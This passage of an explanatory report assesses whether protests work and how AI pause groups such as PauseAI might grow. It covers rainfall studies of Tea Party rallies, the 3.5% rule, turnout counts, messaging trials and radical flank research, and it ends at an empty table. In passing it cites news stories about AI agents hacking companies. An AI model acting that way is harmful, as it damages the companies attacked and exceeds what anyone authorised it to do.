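*Do Political Protests Matter* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rain as a natural experiment to study the Tea Party, a conservative and libertarian movement. The movement held its first large national rallies on 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing US tax returns. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people took part in more than 500 rallies. The organisers could not move the date to avoid bad weather.

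Madestam and colleagues first sorted 2,758 counties by whether at least 0.1 inches of rain fell on the day of the rallies, as it did in 588 of them. Because wetter places may also differ politically, they compared counties with a similar historical chance of rain in April. They also controlled for income, race, unemployment and earlier election results. Rain on the day of the rallies had no significant relationship with how counties had voted in 2008, as one would expect if it fell at random.

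Madestam and colleagues next checked that rain kept people at home, and found that it cut attendance by about half, from an average of 0.16% of a county's population. They were therefore comparing full-sized rallies with half-sized ones, and did not directly measure what happens in places with no rally. They then followed the rainy and dry places up to the midterm elections of November 2010.

| Outcome | Difference where it stayed dry | Average |
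|---|---|---|
| Share of population at the 2009 rallies | +0.08 points | 0.16% |
| Share of population at the 2010 rallies | +0.065 points | 0.07% |
| Strong support for the Tea Party, October 2010 | +5.7 points | 12% |
| Republican votes as a share of population, 2010 | +1.04 points | 15% |
| Democratic votes as a share of population, 2010 | no significant difference | 12.8% |
| Republican share of the vote, 2010 | +1.55 points | 52.5% |
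| House members' conservative voting score, 2010 (0–100) | +3.2 to +4.3 points | about 40 |

Republicans gained votes in the dry counties, but Democrats did not lose a significant number. This suggests that the rallies worked mainly by bringing out sympathetic voters who would otherwise have stayed home. In a survey taken weeks before the election, people in dry districts also rated themselves 6.7 percentage points more likely to vote.

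The American Conservative Union based its 2010 voting score for House members on 24 votes, so a difference of about four points means a member from a dry district cast roughly one more conservative vote that year. These members were already in office before the midterms, so they had changed their behaviour rather than lost their seats. Democrats in dry districts were also 9.4 percentage points more likely to retire before the election.

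If rain affected the vote only by keeping people away from the rallies, each additional protester produced about 12 more Republican votes, with a wide margin of error from about four to 21. Madestam and colleagues also estimate that the rallies brought the Republicans between 3.2 and 5.8 million votes nationwide, which works out at about seven votes per protester.

One person at a rally can affect several votes if the rally builds an organisation that keeps working afterwards. Counties where it stayed dry for the rallies had about 13% more local organisers in 2010, and their residents gave more money to a Tea Party fund. Researchers who interviewed activists reported that founders of local groups often first met at rallies. Local newspapers in dry areas also printed about 20–25% more articles on the Tea Party in the week of the rallies, but this gap soon closed and reopened only around a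 few later events.

Madestam and colleagues doubt that big crowds worked by showing politicians what voters already thought. Differences in crowd size caused by the weather don't reflect differences in opinion, so the effect should have shrunk as polls and elections gave politicians better evidence. Instead, the effect on House members was at least as large in 2010 as in 2009.

### Can rain be trusted?

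Later studies that use weather mostly find that peaceful protests move votes or attitudes in the direction protesters want. Larreboure and González found that larger Women's March protests in 2017 raised both voter turnout in the 2018 House elections and the vote for women candidates of either party. Klein Teeselink and Melios found that counties with more Black Lives Matter protests in 2020 shifted towards the Democrats. Omar Wasow's study of the 1960s, which also uses rain, found that violent protests moved votes away from the direction protesters wanted.

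Hungerman and Moorthy studied the first Earth Day, in April 1970, which is the closest case to a reform campaign. Where bad weather spoiled the events, people who were of school age at the time were less supportive of environmental spending 10 to 20 years later, and the air contained more carbon monoxide. A long-lasting effect on pollution is encouraging for reformers, but it is surprising enough to raise the suspicion that the weather was a proxy for some other cause.

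All of these studies rely on the assumption that weather affects politics only through the protest, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Madestam and colleagues acknowledge that rain might also make a rally less inspiring for those who attend, or keep reporters away. In that case the rallies still mattered, but the estimate of 12 votes per protester would be wrong. The political scientist Jonathan Mellon has since reviewed the many studies that use weather in this way and listed 194 variables that other researchers had linked to it, any of which could be another way that rain affects votes.

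A few weather systems covered most of the 588 wet counties, so the counties were not independent experiments, and ordinary statistical tests can exaggerate how certain a result is. Madestam and colleagues addressed this by repeating the analysis with rain from 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008, when there were no Tea Party rallies. If the original result was a coincidence of geography, those days should often produce an effect just as large.

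Only 1% of the other days produced an estimate for attendance as large as the rally day's. For the Republican share of the vote, 9% did, so that result is fairly weak on its own. For all outcomes combined, the figure was 3%. The whole pattern is unlikely to be a fluke, but the evidence that the rallies changed votes is weaker than the evidence that they built the movement.

Estimates based on rainfall also capture only the effect of protesters who stay at home when it is wet. Madestam and colleagues suggest that these people may be more moderate and better at persuading their neighbours. If so, adding a committed activist to a march would have less effect than the rainfall estimates imply.

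### How large an effect can a campaign expect?

A reform campaign that can draw large crowds across a country might shift vote shares, or a legislator's chance of supporting it, by a few percentage points. The effect of a smaller campaign would probably be too small for these methods to detect. The Tea Party's extra attendance on a dry day was about 0.08% of the population, which today would be roughly 600 people in an average congressional district, or about 280,000 across the United States.

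Even this may be optimistic for AI groups. The Republican Party stood to gain from Tea Party supporters' votes, and in every House race those supporters could choose between a Republican and a Democrat. PauseAI stays out of party politics, and a voter worried about AI may find that both candidates say much the same about it. But legislators who have no settled party line on AI may be easier to persuade than those who had to choose a side on taxes and health care.

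Effects of this size can decide close elections and close votes in Congress. A gain of 1.55 points in vote share changes the gap between two candidates by about three points, enough to flip a tight race but not a safe seat. In the House, suppose that 210 of the 435 members support a pause bill, eight short of a majority, and that large protests in the other 225 districts make each of those members about four percentage points more likely to vote for it, as the Tea Party result would suggest. The bill gains about nine votes and passes. If only 150 members support it at first, protests in all the other districts add about 12 votes, and the bill falls more than 50 votes short of a majority.

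## How large and how broad does a movement have to be?

No known level of turnout guarantees that a reform campaign will win. Bigger protests seem to have bigger effects, as the Tea Party rallies suggest, but the target that activists quote most often, 3.5% of the population, comes from campaigns to bring down governments or end occupations. AI groups are far from that target, as their largest protest so far drew about 1,000 people by the highest count. They might grow faster by allying with unions, climate groups and opponents of data centres, but supporters of a pause disagree about whether such alliances would strengthen the movement or change what it demands.

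### Where does the 3.5% rule come from?

In *The Rebel's Dilemma* (1995), the political scientist Mark Lichbach proposed that 5% of a population could topple a government. He also thought no opposition movement would ever attract more than 5%. People who want a government gone benefit from its fall whether or not they take part, so most leave the risks to others.

Erica Chenoweth tested this idea on NAVCO, the dataset of mostly maximalist campaigns, and announced the result in a 2013 talk. No campaign that drew at least 3.5% of the population had failed, and all of the campaigns that large were nonviolent.

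Only attendance at a campaign's largest event, usually a mass demonstration, counts towards the 3.5%. The figure is not a running total of everyone who took part, according to Commons Library, an online collection of resources for activists. In Britain, 3.5% of the population is about 2.4 million people. Ten marches of 240,000 people each would not reach the threshold, even if nobody went to more than one.

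Chenoweth gives reasons why a crowd of that size might be decisive. It can disrupt the economy enough to hurt the people in power. It suggests that many more people sympathise than took part, and it may win over others. It can also convince officials and business leaders that the movement is about to win, and so give them a reason to change sides.

Activists have often treated the 3.5% figure as a guarantee. One organiser told Harvard Magazine that it had become "kind of a golden rule" (*The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy*, 2025). The organisers of the Hands Off protests against President Trump in April 2025 said they were working towards 3.5% and that history showed change was "inevitable" at that level. Stop AI wants 3.5% of Americans, or about 12 million people, to protest against AI. The No Kings protests of October 2025 drew nearly 7 million people, or about 2% of the US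 population.

### Does reaching 3.5% guarantee success?

A movement can fail even when more than 3.5% of the population takes part, according to *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024, first issued in 2020). A movement in Bahrain failed between 2011 and 2014 although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. An opposition movement in Brunei also passed the threshold and failed. Chenoweth points out that both countries were small monarchies with powerful foreign allies, Saudi Arabia and Britain. That explanation is plausible, but it means that a movement's chances depend on its opponent's allies as well as its own size.

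Chenoweth found that most of the mass nonviolent movements that succeeded never mobilised 3.5% of the population. Nearly all the campaigns that reached that level won, but many smaller ones did too, so falling short does not in itself mean that a campaign has failed. People also get the rule backwards. A page on the website of Harvard Kennedy School, where Chenoweth works, describes it as the observation that most successful movements have mobilised at least 3.5%.

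The rule also rests on very few cases. According to Convergence, a magazine for political organisers, the eleventh-largest uprising in NAVCO by share of population was the First Intifada, the Palestinian revolt against Israeli occupation, which drew 3.45% in its peak year of 1990. NAVCO classes it as mainly nonviolent and as a failure. Even if each of the ten larger campaigns in that version of the dataset had a one in four chance of failing, there would still be about a 6% chance that all ten would succeed.

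The Intifada also shows how arbitrary the exact number is. Taken literally, the rule implies that the Palestinians would have won with 152,000 participants instead of 150,000. Chenoweth derived the threshold from campaigns that were already over, and a threshold set that way will fall just above the largest failure among them. Another failure found later, such as Bahrain's, could raise the threshold or eliminate it.

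Convergence also argues that large turnouts are a by-product of good organising at the right moment, and that activists mistake them for the cause of victory. Reverse causation is possible too, because people are more willing to join a movement that already looks likely to win. Chenoweth accepts much of this, and thinks momentum, organisation, leadership and staying power probably matter as much as numbers and often precede them.

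The campaigns in the dataset took place before anyone had heard of the rule, and most of them before social media. Their organisers had to spend months or years building networks to mobilise so many people. A campaign that reaches 3.5% through a viral post may have none of those networks, so Chenoweth says nobody knows whether the rule will hold for movements that deliberately aim for it. The fall in success rates since the 1990s is a further reason for doubt. *Only a moment in time* (Dahl et al., 2026) cites the Arab Spring of 2011, after which many rulers stayed in power and others gave way to new authoritarian governments.

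### Does the rule apply to a campaign against AI?

The 3.5% rule probably doesn't apply to an AI pause, because a pause is a policy reform and the rule is based on campaigns to overthrow governments or win territorial independence. Chenoweth has warned, according to Commons Library, that the findings may not carry over to movements whose goals differ from those in NAVCO. The researcher Kyle Matthews raised the same objection in 2020 to Extinction Rebellion's use of the rule in planning its climate protests in Britain. An elected government can wait for protests to end, and most voters will be thinking about other issues at the next election.

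PauseAI UK has sketched a future in which a million people march on Westminster after an AI disaster and the prime minister is obliged to open talks on a pause. Britain has already seen a march on that scale. In February 2003, between 750,000 and two million people, by rival estimates, marched through London against the invasion of Iraq, and British troops joined the invasion the following month. Even the highest estimate is just under 3.5% of the population, so the march does not contradict the 3.5% rule, but it gives reason to doubt that one enormous march would force a prime minister to act.

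A treaty also raises the question of whose population to count. Success in Britain alone would not stop training runs in the United States or China. In China, 3.5% of the population is nearly 50 million people, and the government does not permit independent mass protest.

### What do politicians notice about a protest?

Reform campaigns have no known size threshold, but there is evidence that politicians respond to size. In *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed Belgian national and regional politicians television news reports of a demonstration. Across the reports, they varied four features that the sociologist Charles Tilly thought gave protests their force: how respectable the protesters seemed, whether they agreed with each other, how many came and how committed they were.

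The protesters' numbers and unity persuaded the politicians most, affecting how important they thought the issue was, what position they took and what they intended to do about it. The politicians' existing views still mattered a great deal, and the experiment measured intentions stated just after watching a news report, not votes. It is nonetheless closer to the AI groups' situation than NAVCO is, because the protesters needed to persuade elected politicians.

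The evidence that breadth helps comes mostly from movements against governments. Sirianne Dahlum, in *Joining Forces* (2023), found that uprisings were more likely to lead to democracy when they were carried out by coalitions of several social groups. Earlier work by Dahlum and colleagues found that movements dominated by industrial workers had an especially good record.

These findings have conflicting implications for a reform campaign. Inviting unions, artists and climate activists to a march should make it larger, but it may look less united if they carry signs with different demands.

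### How many people protest against AI?

PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, had two participants. One of them, who now directs the group, described the day to Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. By the summer of 2025, the group could gather a few dozen people.

*Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gives the highest count for any AI protest since then, around 1,000 people at PauseAI's London rally on 21 November 2026. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reported only that hundreds of people marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street (*İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*). Both could be roughly right if 800 or 900 people came. But Mills doesn't give a source for the count, and it may be too high if it came from the organisers, who tend to count generously.

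| Date | Place | Organisers | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London, Google DeepMind | PauseAI UK | 2 | Foot |
| Summer 2025 | London | PauseAI | a few dozen | Transformer |
| February 2026 | London, King's Cross | PauseAI, Pull the Plug | 300 at peak, 500 over the day | Transformer |
| 20 October 2026 | San Francisco, OpenAI | Irreplaceable | about two dozen | KQED |
| 21 November 2026 | London, Downing Street | PauseAI | 1,000, or "hundreds" | Mills, Anadolu Ajansı |
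| 5 December 2026 | London, Downing Street | Extinction Rebellion, Pull the Plug | hundreds | Mills |

About 300 people were present at the busiest moment of the February event, while Pull the Plug's estimate of 500 covers everyone who came to the march or the discussion afterwards. Chenoweth's method would use a figure closer to the peak count.

The protest at OpenAI was one of the rallies that Irreplaceable organised that day across 50 American cities and college campuses. If each had drawn two dozen people, the national total would have been about 1,200. Some were probably larger, but nobody seems to have published a total. The number of rallies shows that the group has contacts in many places, which is useful for lobbying Congress, but it is weak evidence of how many people came.

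### Could AI protests reach 3.5% of Britain?

In spring 2026 PauseAI UK said that attendance at its protests had doubled about every seven months since it began, though it called the growth only "(very) roughly" exponential. If the November march drew 1,000 people and the trend continued, the number of doublings needed to reach 2.4 million would be

log₂(2,400,000 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 11.2

At seven months each, those doublings would take about six and a half years, until the middle of 2033. If only 500 people marched in November, the group would need one more doubling, which would add seven months. The starting count therefore makes little difference to the forecast when the growth rate is fixed. The growth rate matters far more, and the table shows how hard it is to estimate from the available counts.

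| Figures used | Doubling time | Time to reach 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI UK's estimate, starting from 1,000 | 7 months | 6.5 years |
| 300 in February, 1,000 in November | 5 months | 4.7 years |
| 150 in February, 1,000 in November | 3 months | 3 years |
| 300 in February, 500 in November | 12 months | 12 years |

The third row uses 150 because PauseAI and Pull the Plug each supplied about half the February marchers, while PauseAI organised the November march. The last row takes "hundreds" to mean 500. The forecast is of no practical use because it ranges from three to 12 years depending on how the two crowds were counted.

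Growth has also come in jumps. After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 and news stories about AI agents hacking companies, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days, Foot reported. Joseph Miller, the group's director, said that growth had been steady for three years and then "suddenly" changed. But two months later, the London march drew at most 1,000 people, no more than one for every 20 who had signed up.

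PauseAI UK's explanation for its growth suggests that the growth will slow down. The group pictures the population as a bell curve, in which each person needs a certain amount of evidence before AI worries them, and expects more people to pass that point as AI improves. Growth is fastest at the thin edge of the curve, where each increase in evidence brings in several times as many people as were already there. Nearer the middle, the same increase adds more people but a smaller percentage. If evidence built up at a steady pace, the movement would take nearly nine years to reach 3.5% of the population, and its doubling time would have lengthened from seven months to about 14 by then. Faster progress in AI could shorten that, as the group expects. But growth could also be slower, because the people who protest first are the easiest to recruit and most of those who worry about AI will never march.

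### How much can the groups organise?

PauseAI UK is a small organisation. Its staff and activities cost about £100,000 a year, and PauseAI's global body paid the full amount until 2026. The global body then asked national chapters to raise their own money and said it could support the British one only until the end of June. An early appeal raised about £5,000. PauseAI's American group is separate and raises its own funds.

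AI companies have far more to spend than protest groups. A political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has $125 million, nearly a thousand times PauseAI UK's annual budget. Anthropic, however, gave $20 million to Public First Action, which opposes that fund. Protest groups cannot outspend the companies, so they have to rely on volunteers.

Volunteers can be effective in numbers much smaller than 3.5% of the population. PauseAI UK has a second plan, modelled on a campaign by the American sugar industry, whose workers and suppliers phoned one member of Congress for five weeks after a threat to their business. Under the plan, 20 committed volunteers in each constituency would write to their MP and attend meetings together. Britain has 650 constituencies, so the plan needs 13,000 people, fewer than one for every 180 the 3.5% rule would require. At the growth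 rate PauseAI UK claims, it could go from 1,000 people to 13,000 in a little over two years.

That is a more realistic target than 2.4 million, but the comparison with sugar makes it look more promising than it is. Sugar workers were defending their own jobs and would remember at the next election who had threatened them. An MP has less reason to expect the same of people worried about a disaster that may never happen. The volunteers would also need training. One PauseAI volunteer in Australia spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician and came away from the first meeting confused and demoralised. The Australian chapter now shares sample emails and sends experienced members along to meetings.

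### What makes people join?

Two studies suggest that human extinction, the danger PauseAI is best known for, is one of the least effective for campaigners to talk about.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes and showed them, four at a time, to 1,063 people, who picked the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times. The researchers then ranked the themes by how often people picked their messages as most or least compelling.

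Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. Messages about children did well however the researchers worded them. Results for messages about mental health varied more, mainly because people disliked one about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

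Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to picture a danger that nobody has experienced. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did move public opinion, but they argue that its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

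This method forces a choice, so one theme must rank last even if every message would move people to act. It also records what people say is compelling, not what they do. In the same researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw losing one to AI as a political matter. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. The top-ranked theme may therefore produce less action than its score suggests.

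Social Change Lab came closer to measuring action in March 2026, in a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act on an index. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

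A score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers scaled the index to its highest result. If so, 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act on a message about extinction, only that the message did much worse than the others. The groups were also fairly small. The lab's funding proposal on Manifund, a site where projects seek donors, planned for eight versions of the text. If the final trial used eight, about 430 people read each one, and a difference of less than six percentage points between two versions' signing rates could easily be due to chance. The gap on the index between the environment and extinction messages is probably too wide to be due to chance.

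The issues that most alarm people about AI are not necessarily the ones that get them to act. According to Transformer, other research by Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. That finding is about perceived threat, not willingness to act.

In September 2026, however, protesters went to Downing Street after an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to IBTimes UK's *10% Chance of Extinction* (2026). Warnings like this one preceded the largest known surge in PauseAI UK's support, although the stories about hacking agents may have contributed. People may respond differently to a widely reported warning from someone who builds AI than to the same idea in a paragraph written for an experiment. Neither study tested whether it matters who delivers the message,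 and both came before the surge.

The surge and the trials may also involve different people. A message that fails to persuade most of the public can still recruit a committed minority, which could be enough for a group that needs 13,000 volunteers but not for one that needs 2.4 million. There is also little sign that the messages undermine one another. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate harms.

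### Should AI groups ally with other movements?

These results support building alliances. If people act more readily on the environment, jobs and children than on extinction, a movement that wants large numbers should welcome people who care about those issues. Maxime Fournes, who leads PauseAI's global body, told the crowd at a march in February that people with different concerns had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down", according to Transformer. The guest speakers included a lecturer who had won a legal case against Apple and hardly mentioned AI, and many marchers talked about water use, data centres or the theft of artists' work. Most had not followed that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which suggests that the march attracted people who don't follow AI closely.

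Irreplaceable has gone further by including unions, civil rights leaders and climate activists from the start. Unlike people on a mailing list, union members can strike together. Local campaigns against data centres also bring in people who would never attend an AI protest, and give them a local decision they can influence.

Supporters of breadth also argue that a specific harm can lead to a wide-ranging law. In Britain, the death of the teenager Molly Russell after she had seen harmful material on Instagram turned attention to how social media companies design their products. The Online Safety Act that followed covers much more than the content she saw, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. This example supports the argument about regulation, but it is weaker evidence for a pause, because Parliament could regulate every chatbot in the country without limiting which models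 companies train.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Leicht argues that a popular movement would do more harm than good. He starts from the same fact as the case for breadth, that most people who want AI regulated are not thinking of extinction. A mass movement would therefore have to draw on fears about jobs, the environment and big technology companies. Because those issues offer simpler demands and clearer victories, they would gradually take over and turn the movement into an "everything bagel of populist commitments".

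Leicht argues that the movement would also find it hard to change its demands. Useful rules for AI depend on technical details that keep shifting, but supporters tend to see such changes as a betrayal. His example is a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a limit of 10²⁵ operations, which he thought was already unworkable. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether fewer people are dying. AI campaigners have no comparable measure of extinction risk, so they have no agreed way to tell when their demands have stopped being useful.

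PauseAI's 2024 proposal contains exactly those limits, so Leicht has a point. But most supporters march for a pause rather than a particular number of operations, so PauseAI could raise the limit in its proposal without asking them to believe anything new. Leicht's objection is stronger against a movement that wins a law with an outdated limit, because a law takes much longer to amend than a proposal on a website.

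There are already signs of the mix that Leicht expects. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. In London, Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people to march on 5 December in climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student blocs. The invitation mentions neither extinction nor a pause. Pull The Plug has never asked for a pause, so it would be a mistake to count its marchers as supporters of one.

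Breadth did not obviously bring larger numbers either. PauseAI's march in November and the broader march two weeks later followed much the same route, from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. The first drew either hundreds of people or around 1,000, and the second drew hundreds. This is only one comparison, and PauseAI may have more members or have advertised more. But it suggests that listing many causes on a sign-up form does not necessarily bring their supporters to a march.

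Leicht also worries that a movement built with donors' money would make genuine public concern look artificial. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. He thinks senators listened because the opposition, led by figures such as Steve Bannon, was plainly not the work of AI safety groups. Supporters of the ban could have dismissed the phone calls against it if professional organisers had been behind them. Any group with a few large funders faces this danger, but it is less serious for a group that tens of thousands of people join in a week because of something in the news.

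Some people who want a pause fear that AI companies would turn it to their own advantage. The United States created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to control the railways, and on some accounts the railways came to use it to suppress competition. AI companies might likewise accept a halt that exempts approved safety research, then approve their own research. PauseAI's organisers reply that a specific demand makes such tricks easier to spot. One of them, who had worked on climate campaigns, objected to a proposal for ethical investment guidelines on AI because companies had used similar schemes to look greener than they were.

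Leicht instead recommends narrow groups that each speak for people with a clear interest, such as artists on copyright or workers on automation. He praises Encode, a youth group that has campaigned against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Separate groups can support the same bill for their own reasons and part ways afterwards. This avoids much of the risk of capture, but narrow groups will mostly win narrow laws. None of the groups he gives as examples would naturally demand a pause.

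A coalition could combine these approaches by agreeing on one demand and leaving each member to explain its own reasons. Wouters and Walgrave's finding about unity gives some support for this, since the politicians in their study saw whether the protesters agreed. The coalition will last only while its members need the same thing. A company that ran its data centres entirely on new wind and solar power would meet many of the climate groups' objections and none of PauseAI's. A company that promised not to cut jobs might satisfy a union while training a more powerful model.

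Alliances also risk making AI a partisan issue in the United States, as happened with climate change, which one party took up and the other turned against. AI has not yet divided the parties this way. In June 2026 both Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own shares in AI companies. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Trump voters were among those most receptive to messages about weapons of mass destruction, and they describe children's safety as a concern of both parties. But unions, climate groups and civil rights organisations mostly lean left, so a coalition of them could make AI look like a left-wing issue even if its members didn't intend that.

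That would be especially damaging to a campaign for a treaty, because the Senate can approve one only by a two-thirds vote. If all 100 senators voted and each party had 50 seats, a treaty would need at least 17 votes from each party. If a march won over every Democrat but alienated all but a few Republicans, the treaty would fail regardless of the march's size.

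## Do disruptive protests help or hurt moderate groups?

Disruptive protest usually makes the protesters less popular. Moderate groups in the same movement are often unharmed and sometimes gain a little support, though the gain may last only weeks. Nearly all the evidence comes from the climate, animal rights and civil rights movements. Nobody seems to have measured the effect for AI, where moderate groups may be too little known to benefit.

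A movement's radical flank is the part with more extreme tactics or demands than its moderate groups. The radical flank effect is the increase or decrease the flank causes in the moderate groups' support or success.

### Did radicals help the civil rights movement?

In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, the sociologist Herbert Haines challenged the belief that radicals had done the American civil rights movement more harm than good. He collected figures on the outside income of seven organisations from 1952 to 1970, including gifts from individuals, churches, unions and foundations. The National Urban League was the most moderate and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) the most radical.

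The moderate groups' income generally rose from 1957, and the whole movement's income grew sharply in the 1960s. After 1965, income fell at SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, the two most radical groups. Haines concluded that the radicals had prompted white donors to support the moderates. He thought politicians had reacted in the same way, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 met long-standing demands of the moderate groups during a racial crisis.

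Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, points out that 46% of Haines's income figures were estimates or missing. His seven organisations also do not include the Black Muslims or the Black Panthers, although Haines credits both with making the moderates more acceptable. The Panthers did not exist until 1966, so they cannot explain a rise that began in 1957. Publicity for the cause could have brought in money for every group during the early 1960s. The split after 1965 fits Haines's theory better, but donors who disliked SNCC's new direction may have given the same money to moderate groups instead, which would help those groups without winning the movement any new supporters.

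A radical flank could make the public view moderate groups more or less favorably. After reading about activists who smash windows, people may find a group that lobbies politicians more reasonable by contrast, or they may conclude that everyone in the movement is like those activists. A flank can also influence a government directly. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, note that officials may settle with moderates to end a crisis, or may crack down on the whole movement. They also cite a study of the Texas women's movement, in which moderates gained by publicly distancing themselves from radicals.

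### What do experiments find?

*The Activist's Dilemma*, by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, reports three experiments in which people read about animal rights, Black Lives Matter or anti-Trump protesters. Support was lower when the protesters used extreme tactics, because readers identified with them less. In the animal rights experiment, average support was 3.07 for a group that marched peacefully and 2.60 for one that broke the law, for instance by breaking into a testing laboratory. Support for an even more extreme group was about the same, at 2.62. The dilemma is that the tactics that get publicity also tend to reduce support. In two further studies, activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they expected those tactics to win public support.

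Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested how a group's tactics and demands affect people's views of a moderate group in the same movement. In two online experiments, 2,772 Americans each read about two groups with a shared cause. The first group used either peaceful or radical tactics and made either moderate or radical demands. The second was always moderate and its description never changed, so any difference in how people judged it came from what they had read about the first.

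The radical animal rights group blocked traffic, blocked entrances to meat producers' offices and threw blood on delivery trucks, and some of its members advocated violence. The radical climate group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

| Outcome | First group peaceful | First group radical |
|---|---|---|
| **Animal rights (1–7)** | | |
| Support for the first group | 3.94 | 2.99 |
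| Support for the moderate group | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| **Climate (100-point scale)** | | |
| How radical the moderate group's tactics seemed | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| Identification with the moderate group | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Support for the moderate group | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for the moderate group | 48.9 | 53.1 |

Support for the moderate group rose slightly in both experiments. In the animal rights experiment, its gain was about a quarter of the extreme group's loss. The results fit a contrast effect, because the same moderate group seemed less radical next to an extreme one. Republicans and Democrats reacted alike, and support for wider goals, such as climate policy, did not change.

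Radical demands had little effect on support for the moderates. A group that wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year increased that support no more than one that wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years. The experiments measured support for groups rather than rules, so they neither support nor refute the argument, sometimes made by activists, that demanding a total ban makes a milder rule look reasonable. If the result holds for AI, Stop AI's blockades would affect how people see PauseAI more than Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban would.

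Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design made the two groups easy to contrast. Participants read about both within minutes, and no politician or newspaper was telling them that the groups were the same. Later results are less consistent. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had people read invented news articles about two other campaigns. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the first experiment (485 participants), but only reduced support for the radicals in the second (455 participants).

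### Do moderates gain after real protests?

In November 2022, the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed a representative sample of 1,415 people before and after the disruption. Within two weeks, those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also identified more with Friends of the Earth, an established and more moderate group, and supported it more.

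The survey had no comparison group that missed the news, so it cannot rule out other explanations. For example, people who began following climate stories that fortnight would probably have learned more about both organisations. The effect was also small. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) write in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* that surveys around real events have supported the radical flank effect only "to a very small extent".

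In Germany, the effect depended on the audience. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate attitudes to Fridays for Future, a group that mostly holds authorised marches, in 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight outlets. They then compared the effect of recent coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, with the effect of the same amount of coverage of Fridays for Future. The table gives the change in the odds that a comment took a more favourable view of Fridays for Future.

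| Commenters at | After 10 more articles on Fridays for Future | After 10 more articles on Last Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning outlets | −10% | +7% |
| Right-leaning outlets | +4% | −5% |

News coverage of roadblocks helped the moderates with readers of left-leaning outlets and hurt them with readers of right-leaning ones. People who comment on news sites are unusually engaged, which may explain why they split along political lines and the American participants did not. In the news articles, Last Generation gave the moderates a relative advantage, but only because attitudes to Fridays for Future became less favorable when that group received a lot of coverage.

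These gains did not last, and over longer periods coverage of Last Generation had no distinct effect on how news articles treated Fridays for Future. At left-leaning outlets, the odds of a favourable comment rose by 14% for every 100 articles about Fridays for Future and by 7% for every 100 about Last Generation.

### Does the public turn against the cause?

Most studies find that people can dislike disruptive protesters without turning against their cause. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, that found no loss of support for climate action or the wider climate movement. In a German experiment, Joly found that people disapproved of obstructive tactics but supported the activists' goals as much as before. *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes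 and civil disobedience*, a study of German survey data, found that climate concern rose by about 1.0 percentage point after marches and 1.6 points after confrontational protests, too small a difference to say which worked better. In contrast, the preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports lower support for climate policies as well as for the movement.

*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, by Vandeweerdt and a collaborator, reports preliminary results from a British trial that used real news. They collected every mainstream news article about disruptive environmental protests from the two years up to October 2025 and drew 100 at random, giving widely read articles a better chance of selection. 2,573 people each read one article, and 649 others read none. The table treats the reported changes as percentage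 points.

| Share of participants who | Read no article | Read one article |
|---|---|---|
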